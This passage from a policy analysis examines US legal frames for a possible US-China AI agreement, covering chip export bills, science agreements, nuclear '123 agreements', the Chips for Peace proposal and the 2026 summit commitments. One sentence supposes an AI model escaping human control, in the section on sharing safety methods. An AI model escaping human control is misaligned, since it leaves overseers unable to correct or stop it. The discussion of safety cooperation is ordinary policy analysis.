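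The arguments for the bills could also be used against an agreement. Mast wants America to "win the AI arms race", and Banks wants to ensure continued American dominance. The certification on installed computing power is based on the premise that the United States should stay ahead. A member of Congress who voted for the bill on these grounds could reasonably vote against clause A, which would hold American and Chinese developers to the same ceiling. Other members might support both the bills and clause A. Warren, who backs all three chip bills, told the December hearing that the country needs to rein in unlimited AI development.

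Companies would also take different sides on the agreement than on the chip bills. Restricting chip sales costs Nvidia money and hinders the Chinese competitors of American AI developers. A cap on training would limit the American developers themselves, so a company that lobbied for the chip bills might lobby against the agreement.

A president could probably carry out clause C under existing law. If the bills became law, however, their mandatory ban on the best chips would prevent a president acting alone from promising China a presumption of approval for Blackwell chips. Lifting the ban early would require a new statute, or perhaps a treaty that courts would apply directly.

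H200 sales would remain possible, but an official might struggle to certify that a large sale does not reduce the American lead, because any such sale adds to China's computing power. This requirement could change in the final text. The July summary from Banks's office refers to American supply, foundry capacity, existing limits on who may use the chips, and unauthorized remote access, but not to the American lead.

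The exemption for American cloud companies creates the opposite problem. Clause C would restrict chips for every country outside the agreement, but the bill would let these companies install chips in most of those countries without a license. The Commerce Department might have to narrow the exemption, which would require permission from Congress.

In other ways the statutes would make an agreement easier to run. Clause B depends on inspectors finding undeclared clusters, and location tracking under the Chip Security Act would help them do so, but only if the clusters contain exported American chips. The MATCH Act's controls on chipmaking machines fit clause C well, because the draft by Scher and colleagues gives machine sales no presumption of approval even between members. Inspections under clause B could also provide a way to check what a Chinese buyer does with its chips, which critics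 of the January rule found missing.

The ban could also help American negotiators. A president who can relax chip controls at will may come under pressure to do so for a quick trade concession, which the Democratic senators complained about in 2025. If only Congress can relax them, Beijing has to offer something that Congress would accept. But the president loses the ability to reward China quickly for agreeing to inspections. If Congress enacts the ban in December 2026 and it runs from that date, it will expire in mid-2028. A president could then offer China licenses for Blackwell chips as part of an agreement, unless Congress had renewed the ban in the next defense bill.

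## Scientific cooperation: the US-China science agreement and the technology deals with allies

Congress plays a much smaller part in science agreements than in arms control, trade or chip exports. The United States has 60 general agreements on science and technology, and agencies have made more than 2,000 narrower ones under them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Officials normally sign these agreements without a vote in Congress, so scientific cooperation looks like the easiest frame for a president who wants an AI agreement quickly.

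### Who makes science agreements

Congress set the basic rules for international scientific cooperation in Title V of the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1979* (1978). Title V requires the president to start international scientific activities that build on the government's own research and benefit the United States and other countries. It also makes the Secretary of State responsible for coordinating all major science agreements. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must weigh a proposal's scientific merit, possible commercial effects and risks to national security. Before talks begin, the Secretary must let other agencies, including those responsible for trade and security, check the proposal against their own policies.

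Title V doesn't require Congress to vote on agreements, and it doesn't expressly authorize the president to conclude binding ones. It assumes that the executive branch makes them, and it establishes who is in charge. The statute on the Trade Representative has a similar gap, which members of Congress have complained about. They have had less reason to complain about science agreements, which seldom affect tariffs or require changes in American law.

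Congress has also given up some of the information it once received. In 1995 it repealed a reporting requirement in Title V. The defense act for fiscal year 2003 required four agencies to report every two years on how the science agreement with China helped China's economy, military and industry, but Congress repealed that requirement in 2016. The State Department's monthly reports on executive agreements now provide some of this information, but only after the agreements are made.

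### The 1979 agreement with China

President Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement on January 31, 1979, less than four months after Title V became law. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, which had established diplomatic relations weeks earlier. Carter wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so the agreement served foreign policy as well as science from the start.

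The agreement provides a framework for cooperation but doesn't require any particular project. It covers joint research and exchanges of scientists, students and information. A joint commission plans the work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy leads the American side, and the Ministry of Science and Technology leads the Chinese side. Agencies have added about 30 protocols and 40 smaller agreements on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. All of the work is subject to each country's laws.

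Supporters point to large benefits for public health. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. Critics answer that China has been an unreliable partner. According to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

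Critics also complain that the research transfers technology to China. In 2017 American patent officials found more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that China had commercialized without any commercial benefit to the United States. A joint clean energy center set up in 2009 involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, companies and national laboratories. Officials in both countries praised it, but some American companies thought it had helped Chinese competitors in fields such as electric cars. The center is a closer parallel to AI than flu surveillance is, because its researchers worked on technology that companies hoped to sell.

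The agreement also gave inventions weak protection. It called for the two sides to share the rights to joint inventions fairly, but a Chinese regulation gave the Chinese side the rights to any improvements made in China. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), published on the law blog China IPR, explains that the ministry that negotiated the agreement could not override the regulation, which came from China's cabinet. A US trade case at the World Trade Organization led China to change the regulation in 2019.

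### Short extensions and a lapse

The first Trump administration renewed the agreement in September 2018, with new terms on intellectual property. When it next came up for renewal, in August 2023, relations were worse and the Biden administration wanted more changes. The two governments extended it for six months that August and for another six in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). They had not agreed on new terms when the second extension expired on August 27, 2024.

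The agreement then lapsed for three and a half months. On December 13, five weeks before President Biden left office, officials signed an amended version, backdated to August 27 and due to expire in August 2029. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration", according to McKenzie (2024) in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*.

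The new version is much narrower than earlier ones, which also encouraged cooperation between universities and in the social sciences. It covers only work between the two governments in the hard sciences, but adds an annex on sharing data and some protections for visiting researchers. Each government must use its "best efforts" to let the other's staff and equipment in and out promptly, and neither "should" arbitrarily detain them. Inspectors under clause B of the sample agreement would need firmer guarantees.

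The State Department also said that the pact is limited to basic research and "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The White House's official list of those technologies includes AI. A lawyer could argue that joint safety research doesn't facilitate the "development" of AI, but the pact's limit to government work would still be a problem, because private companies do much of the research on making advanced models safe. Clause D would therefore probably need a new agreement or another amendment.

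### Bills to require notice, and the Wolf Amendment

While the Biden administration was negotiating, sixteen Republican senators, including Marco Rubio, who became secretary of state in 2025, sponsored the Senate's *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act* (2023). It would have required the State Department to notify Congress 30 days before making, renewing or extending a science agreement with China. According to a summary by The Lobby News, the House bill would have revoked any existing agreement unless the department notified Congress about it within 60 days.

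The House bill had support from both parties, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 50 to 0 in March 2024, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The full House passed it on September 9, during a lapse in the agreement. The Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee but never voted on it, so it died when that Congress ended. The bill would have given members of Congress a month to object but no vote.

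Congress has had more success with spending laws. The Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia Republican Frank Wolf, first passed in 2011 and bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law specifically authorizes it. Without such a law, NASA must consult the FBI and certify that the work poses no risk of transferring technology or data that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the work won't knowingly involve Chinese officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses.

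The amendment also covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which leads the American side of the science agreement. The office took part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011 anyway. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks.

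Congress has repeated the amendment in later versions of the bill that funds NASA, which has to pass in some form every year. The fiscal 2026 version, packaged with two other bills, passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. A president can't easily veto a restriction in such a bill because the veto would also stop the money for several agencies.

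If the White House science office ran the joint research in clause D, it would have to certify that the work carried no risk of technology transfer, which would be hard to do for AI research. The Commerce Department could run the research instead, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The Wolf Amendment does not cover the center, but it is part of the annual bill that funds the Commerce Department, so opponents could add the center to the ban the following year.

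### The technology deals of 2025

In the fall of 2025 the Trump administration signed "technology prosperity deals" with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. None is legally binding or commits money. Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House official, said that the deals resemble earlier non-binding statements on quantum technology and that tangible results could take years (McKenzie, 2025, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*).

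The deals promote AI rather than limit it. When Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed the deal with Japan, he said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and described bilateral deals as the alternative. But all three deals also include some safety work, mostly through the countries' AI safety institutes. The table draws on the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* with Britain, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), and a summary of the Korean text in Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*.

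| Partner | Work between AI institutes | Chips and exports |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Measurement and standards, study of the most advanced models, staff exchanges | Promote exports of chips, data centers and models |
| Japan | Measurement and standards, study of advanced models | Promote exports; strictly enforce existing technology protections |
| South Korea | Measurement and standards | Promote trusted exports; enforce protections on computing power |

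The promises on enforcement resemble clause C, which would keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement. Malaysia accepted similar terms in binding language in its 2025 trade agreement. Japan and South Korea promised only to cooperate.

In December 2025 the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain over concerns about Britain's digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). British officials said the pause came after American demands for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

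Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the deal was still only partly revived in late October, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The governments had not settled their disputes over online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies. The Trump administration threatened 100 percent tariffs over such taxes, and in August Britain signaled that it might reconsider its own (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

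The wording of the British memorandum made this easier. It takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a broader trade deal, so the United States could suspend it without giving the 180 days' notice required to end it. The Japanese memorandum took effect on signature, with no such condition. In March 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) listed work on drug supply chains under way under the Japanese deal. Different wording would not have fully protected the British deal, since neither memorandum is binding. But negotiators who want safety research to continue through a tariff dispute should at least avoid making it depend on progress in trade talks.

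### The sample agreement as a science agreement

Clause D, on joint safety research and a hotline, fits the science frame well, and the deals with allies already provide for similar work between AI institutes. Agencies could start the research with money Congress already gives them, unless a spending law prohibited it.

Clause A does not fit Title V, because it would bind private companies and Title V contains no penalties. An official could not use Title V to fine a company for training a model above 10^24 FLOP. Clause B has a similar problem, because an official could not use Title V to make a data center's owner admit foreign inspectors. Some American developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, but they do so voluntarily.

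A president could try to combine the frames by signing clause D as a science agreement first and asking Congress to approve the rest later. The science agreement would be useful even if Congress refused. But signing it first could make Congress more suspicious, especially if members thought the research was a way to commit the country to limits they had not approved.

The science agreement with China has lasted more than four decades under presidents of both parties, apart from the gap in 2024. That may be partly because it requires so little of either government. Such agreements can also lapse without anyone formally ending them. In 2025 the State Department eliminated the office that negotiated and oversaw science agreements. The formal agreement with Japan, which officials had extended for 18 months in July 2024, was then close to expiring, and the department did not answer questions about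 its status. Companies would notice immediately if a compute cap lapsed this way, but an agreement on joint safety research might lapse with hardly anyone outside the agencies noticing.

### Can safety research be kept separate?

Many members of Congress would object that joint AI research with China helps China build better AI. Supporters of clause D can reply that the two governments could share safety research without sharing capability research. The 1979 agreement offers some precedent, because the work under it included nuclear safety even though both countries were developing nuclear weapons.

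The distinction is less clear in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research but then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. The American deals with allies also make the distinction harder to draw. The Japanese memorandum says the work between the two AI institutes should help "drive continued AI adoption", and a senator could quote that as evidence that the government itself sees safety research as a way to promote AI.

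Still, cooperation on some subjects would reveal little. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how to report one without discussing how to train a model. They could also study how to estimate a data center's computing activity from its electricity use, which would help inspectors under clause B. Joint work on training methods would be much riskier, as would exchanges of staff who know how a leading company builds its models. A workable version of clause D would list the permitted subjects, since a general promise to cooperate on "AI safety" could cover the riskier ones too.

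Whether to share a particular method also depends on how much it improves safety compared with how much it helps China compete. If a method made a Chinese model much less likely to escape human control, Americans would benefit too, and sharing it might be worthwhile even if it also made the model slightly more useful. Researchers already publish many such methods, so an agreement to discuss published work would transfer less than critics fear. It would still transfer some practical knowledge, because experts who meet can explain details that papers leave out.

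The two governments could begin with unofficial meetings, which need no agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into such meetings, with American national laboratories helping to organize them. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, one of these laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons and has a center that studies how to monitor international agreements. Sandia's staff have discussed verification with foreign experts while protecting weapons secrets, and joint AI safety research with China would require a similar skill.

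## Civil nuclear cooperation: sharing technology under conditions set by Congress

Since 1954 American companies have been able to sell nuclear reactors only to countries that have an agreement with the United States on how the reactors will be used. Officials call these "123 agreements" after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires them. The president negotiates them, but unlike the science agreements that presidents make without a vote, they must follow conditions that Congress mostly set in advance, and Congress has a fixed period to review each text. The United States has made more than 20 with individual countries, and others with Euratom (the European nuclear community) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

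### What a 123 agreement must contain

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations*, starts from a ban on significant nuclear cooperation and lifts it only for partners with an agreement. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, set out the requirements. Congress tightened them in 1978, four years after India tested its first nuclear device. An agreement must now guarantee nine things, unless the partner is one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (China is one of them):

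1. Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, continue forever on everything the United States transfers.
2. The IAEA applies safeguards to all nuclear material in the country, whoever supplied it.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand its material and equipment back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
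5. The partner passes nothing on without American consent.
6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner gets American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material, because both processes can also produce material for a bomb.
8. The partner gets American approval before storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions cover anything the partner builds with sensitive technology it received.

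An agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses exports and checks many of the same conditions each time. Exports must stop if the president determines that the partner has seriously violated the agreement, or that a partner outside the five recognized nuclear powers has tested a nuclear device. The president can waive the cutoff, but Congress then has 60 days to pass a joint resolution against the waiver.

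### How Congress reviews an agreement

The State Department must assess in writing how the agreement meets the conditions and prepare a classified annex in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The president must determine in writing that the agreement will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to national security. These documents go with the agreement's text to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees.

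The review lasts 90 days, with 30 for consultation and 60 for hearings and a possible vote. The count includes weekends but stops during long recesses, so the review of the 2015 agreement with China took 101 calendar days. If a Congress adjourns for the last time before the count is complete, the count starts again in the next Congress.

What Congress must do depends on whether the president has exempted the agreement from any of the nine conditions. The president may grant an exemption after finding that a condition would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or otherwise endanger national security.

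| | Standard agreement | Exempted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | It can take effect | It cannot take effect |
| What supporters need | Enough votes to sustain a veto in one house | A majority in both houses |
| What opponents need | A majority in both houses, or two thirds if the president vetoes the resolution | A majority in either house |

The standard procedure resembles the review of arms sales but has firmer guarantees than the June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The law requires a resolution to be introduced automatically in each house, so congressional leaders don't have to find a sponsor. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, it goes to the floor anyway under expedited rules.

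### China: twelve years without trade

The Reagan administration signed the first 123 agreement with China in 1985. Congress could have let it take effect without acting, but instead passed a law that approved the agreement and added conditions. The government could not issue export licenses until the president had certified that China would use the exports only for peaceful purposes and had reported to Congress on China's nonproliferation policies.

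No president issued the required report and certification for more than a decade. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation with China in a separate law, so a president who wanted to start trade also needed a waiver. President Clinton issued the waiver, report and certification in January 1998. After another review period ended on March 18, the United States and China could begin to carry out the agreement, twelve years into its thirty-year term.

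The successor agreement went through much faster. President Obama submitted it to Congress on April 21, 2015, eight days after signature, and the review period ended on July 31, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015). It took effect that October for another thirty years. It lets China enrich uranium to just under 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium, and reprocess American-supplied material at safeguarded plants.

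Supporters of an AI agreement with China could take some encouragement from this history. Congress suspended the cooperation without ending the agreement, so a later president could revive it without new negotiations. But a twelve-year delay would outlast an AI agreement with a five-year term, such as the one Finke proposes. China might also refuse to start inspections while Congress held back the chips.

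### India: an exception that needed new laws

India could not meet the standard conditions because it would not put its weapons program under inspection. It has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first device too late to count as one of the five recognized powers. American law therefore treats it as a country without nuclear weapons, which must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

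President George W. Bush wanted an agreement with India anyway, and Congress made it possible through two special laws. The Hyde Act of 2006 exempted cooperation with India from some of the requirements. The second law, which Bush signed on October 8, 2008, approved the agreement with conditions. The two governments signed the agreement two days later, and it took effect that December with a term of forty years. Kerr and Nikitin note that no agreement now in force has used the exempted route.

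Congress also kept the power to review later arrangements for reprocessing fuel. The agreement lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in a new plant under IAEA safeguards. In 2010 the two governments signed an arrangement that sets out how two such plants would operate and lets American officials inspect their physical security. Congress had 30 days to block the arrangement and did not. If India wants to reprocess the fuel in more plants, another arrangement must go to Congress.

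The 2008 law also required the president to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" about negotiations with any other country. A president who asks for one exception may have to accept closer supervision of later agreements.

### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Routine 123 agreements attract little attention. The Biden administration signed one with Thailand in January 2025, six days before leaving office, and the agreement took effect under President Trump that July. The agreement with Saudi Arabia has been a much harder test of the procedure.

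Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the Saudi energy minister signed the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, together with a separate safeguards agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), predicted a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration formally began the review by sending the text to Congress on August 24.

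The main dispute is over conditions that the Atomic Energy Act doesn't contain. Members of both parties have long wanted partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The United Arab Emirates accepted both conditions in 2009, and supporters call the combination the "gold standard". *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the Saudi agreement requires neither. The two countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable, and might then cooperate on it. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a 123 agreement.

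The administration negotiated its own inspection arrangement in place of the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, objects in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that the arrangement seems to cover only sites where the two countries work together. The association also wants the administration to release two classified side letters.

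Congress had tried to prevent this with the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which bars a president from submitting the required assessment for a country without the Additional Protocol until 90 days after sending Congress a report on why the agreement would serve national security. The administration sent a report in November 2025, so the law delayed the agreement without giving Congress a vote. If the Additional Protocol had been one of the nine conditions in section 123, waiving it would have required the approval of both houses.

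The day after Wright signed, Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognized Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. Trump could impose it by refusing to bring the agreement into force, but he could also drop it without anyone's approval.

Seven senators had introduced a bill in March that would have required Congress to approve any Saudi agreement (U.S. Congress, *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026*, 2026). It did not become law, so opponents needed majorities to vote against the deal. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey followed with their own on October 15 (statement from Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint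 Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

On December 1 the two senators expected a Senate vote within about a week. The resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans would control until January, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Some Republicans also had doubts about the deal, and John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that it could make persuading Iran to give up enrichment harder.

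The U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement should take effect later in December, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The incoming Democratic majorities could still obstruct it through legislation, oversight and the budget. Other countries may ask for similar terms, since the Associated Press reported that the administration hopes to reach 20 nuclear deals.

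### Why the design may last

The conditions in section 123 have lasted almost fifty years because a president can't negotiate them away alone. The administration could drop the gold standard for Saudi Arabia because that standard was mostly a policy that presidents usually follow, but it still had to meet the statute's condition of IAEA safeguards on all Saudi nuclear material.

The United States can also withhold further supplies and help after the agreement takes effect. A country that has bought an American reactor may want fuel, parts and technical help for decades, and Washington can check the country's behavior each time it considers a new license. A partner that only made a promise in a joint statement has less to lose by breaking it.

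This arrangement appeals to Congress because it gives members a defined role without requiring them to negotiate. They can concentrate on unusual cases, such as India, and let ordinary ones through. For presidents, the arrangement is easier than a treaty.

But the design governs only what a partner does with American exports, not what the United States builds at home. A 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia doesn't close an American reactor or reduce the American nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates domestic reactors under other parts of the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress could change those rules without consulting any partner. Clause A would therefore need a separate law.

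### Chips for Peace

In a December 1953 speech to the United Nations, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the United States would share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted limits and oversight. The speech led to the creation of the IAEA and influenced later nonproliferation rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposed a similar bargain for AI. O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Lawfare that the proposal mostly combined ideas others had already discussed.

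Under O'Keefe's plan, members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and keeping outsiders from undercutting the agreement. The United States and its allies could enforce the agreement because they dominate the supply of advanced chips. An international body would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts from that body and from other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and AI software.

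Only the last of the three commitments is like section 123. Domestic regulation would need its own statute, and sharing benefits would need money from Congress. O'Keefe expects the export rules to resemble COCOM at first, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a similar plan, in which a "Secure Chips Agreement" built on existing export controls would support an international agency that monitors national AI rules.

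Critics doubt that the nuclear bargain can work for AI. In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series written with a coauthor, Hatz argues that AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material, so governments would struggle to separate the uses they want to share from those they want to stop. Inspectors also can't yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe. Competition makes it hard for a leading country to promise restraint, and restricting chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and start an arms race. Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases.

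Hatz would base an agreement on dangerous capabilities instead of hardware. Developers could continue until a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold agreed in advance, and would then have to take specified precautions. Capability tests track the risk better than chip counts, but inspectors would have to trust the tests.

O'Keefe accepts part of the criticism. AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and nobody knows whether governments can verify AI rules at an acceptable cost. A country could also accept shared chips or models, then withdraw from the agreement and keep them.

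The lack of a "weapons-grade" line is a bigger problem for clause A than for clause C. The compute needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling threefold every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs. But an export law modeled on section 123 requires only a product that partners want and that the United States can track and withhold, whether or not it is as dangerous as uranium.

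China is the hardest country to influence this way. It is building its own chip industry, and the American chips it has bought keep working without further American supplies, although they soon fall behind newer models. A smaller country with no chip industry would depend much more on continued sales.

### Clauses B and C under a chip version of section 123

A law like section 123 could combine clauses B and C by making data center inspections a condition of buying chips. Some of the nuclear conditions would carry over fairly directly.

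| Nuclear condition | Possible version for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on all nuclear material in the country | Inspections of every cluster above sixteen H100s, including those with chips from other suppliers |
| No transfers without American consent | No resale or remote rental to countries outside the agreement |
| American approval before enrichment | Approval before training runs above 10^22 FLOP |
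| Right to demand material back | Return of the chips, or hardware that blocks forbidden uses |

The condition in the first row matters most, because without it a country could admit inspectors to its data centers that use Nvidia chips and train a forbidden model on Huawei chips. Asking China to open all its large data centers would go well beyond what American nuclear law has required of it, because that law exempts the five recognized nuclear powers from the equivalent condition. O'Keefe notes that the hardware in the last row is still speculative.

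Congress would have to pass a new statute first, because section 123 applies only to nuclear cooperation. Even many goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses fall outside it, and exporters need only a license from the Commerce Department, as they do for AI chips. The new statute could amend the Export Control Reform Act, which governs those licenses. It would need to:

- forbid exports of the most capable chips and chipmaking machines to countries without an agreement;
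- list the conditions that every agreement must meet;
- require a security assessment from the State Department and the intelligence agencies;
- give Congress a review period with a guaranteed vote, and require both houses to approve any exemption;
- stop exports to a country that breaks the agreement.

No country would have an agreement on the day the law took effect. Congress would have to give allies time to negotiate, or American chipmakers would immediately lose those customers. Congress would also have to reconcile the new rules with the chip measures in the 2026 defense bill, if those become law. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would need an exception that applied if China accepted inspections.

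Such a statute would put clause C into effect and apply clause B to foreign data centers. But clause B also covers data centers in the United States, and an export law can't require their owners to let Chinese inspectors in. Congress would have to add that duty and set penalties for refusing, as it did for chemical companies in 1998.

The nuclear procedure also offers a way to update technical limits. After a 123 agreement takes effect, the Energy Secretary can settle details such as storage and physical security through "subsequent arrangements", often by publishing a notice and waiting 15 days. Arrangements on reprocessing also require a report to the committees. Congress could let the president lower the sixteen-chip threshold after a similar notice and short wait, but require a longer review before raising it. Even the shorter process would probably take longer than changing the threshold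 under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

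## The 2026 US-China AI talks: security commitments made in a trade channel

Unlike the nuclear agreements with China, the AI commitments that the two governments have made since 2024 did not have to meet conditions that Congress had written into law. The presidents or their aides announced them around summits, and Congress did not vote on any of them. In 2026 the officials who negotiated them were also negotiating tariffs.

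| Summit | Commitment | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | A White House summary of the meeting |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | A remark by the Treasury Secretary and a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate American and Chinese summaries |
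| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Television interviews with American leaders |

### From Lima to Shenzhen

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that this was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. Each government wanted the policy for its own reasons, so neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their account, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

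AI returned to the agenda in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from "nonstate actors".

The Chinese government described the result differently. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Guo spoke about promoting AI and improving its governance, but not about a protocol or nonstate actors, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It presents two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a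 Board of Investment, as the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

The next commitments came out of trade talks. The two negotiating teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

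Trump and Xi met on September 24. Late the next night the White House released a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a communication channel for incidents. They had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

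China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the incident channel and the November dialogue in its own one-page statement, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The two governments' accounts therefore agreed on the main points, unlike in May.

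Neither government explained how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By comparison, the 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

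Bessent described a fuller agenda in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event. In the account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie called for cooperation on trade, science and culture, and only Bessent gave specific plans for AI.

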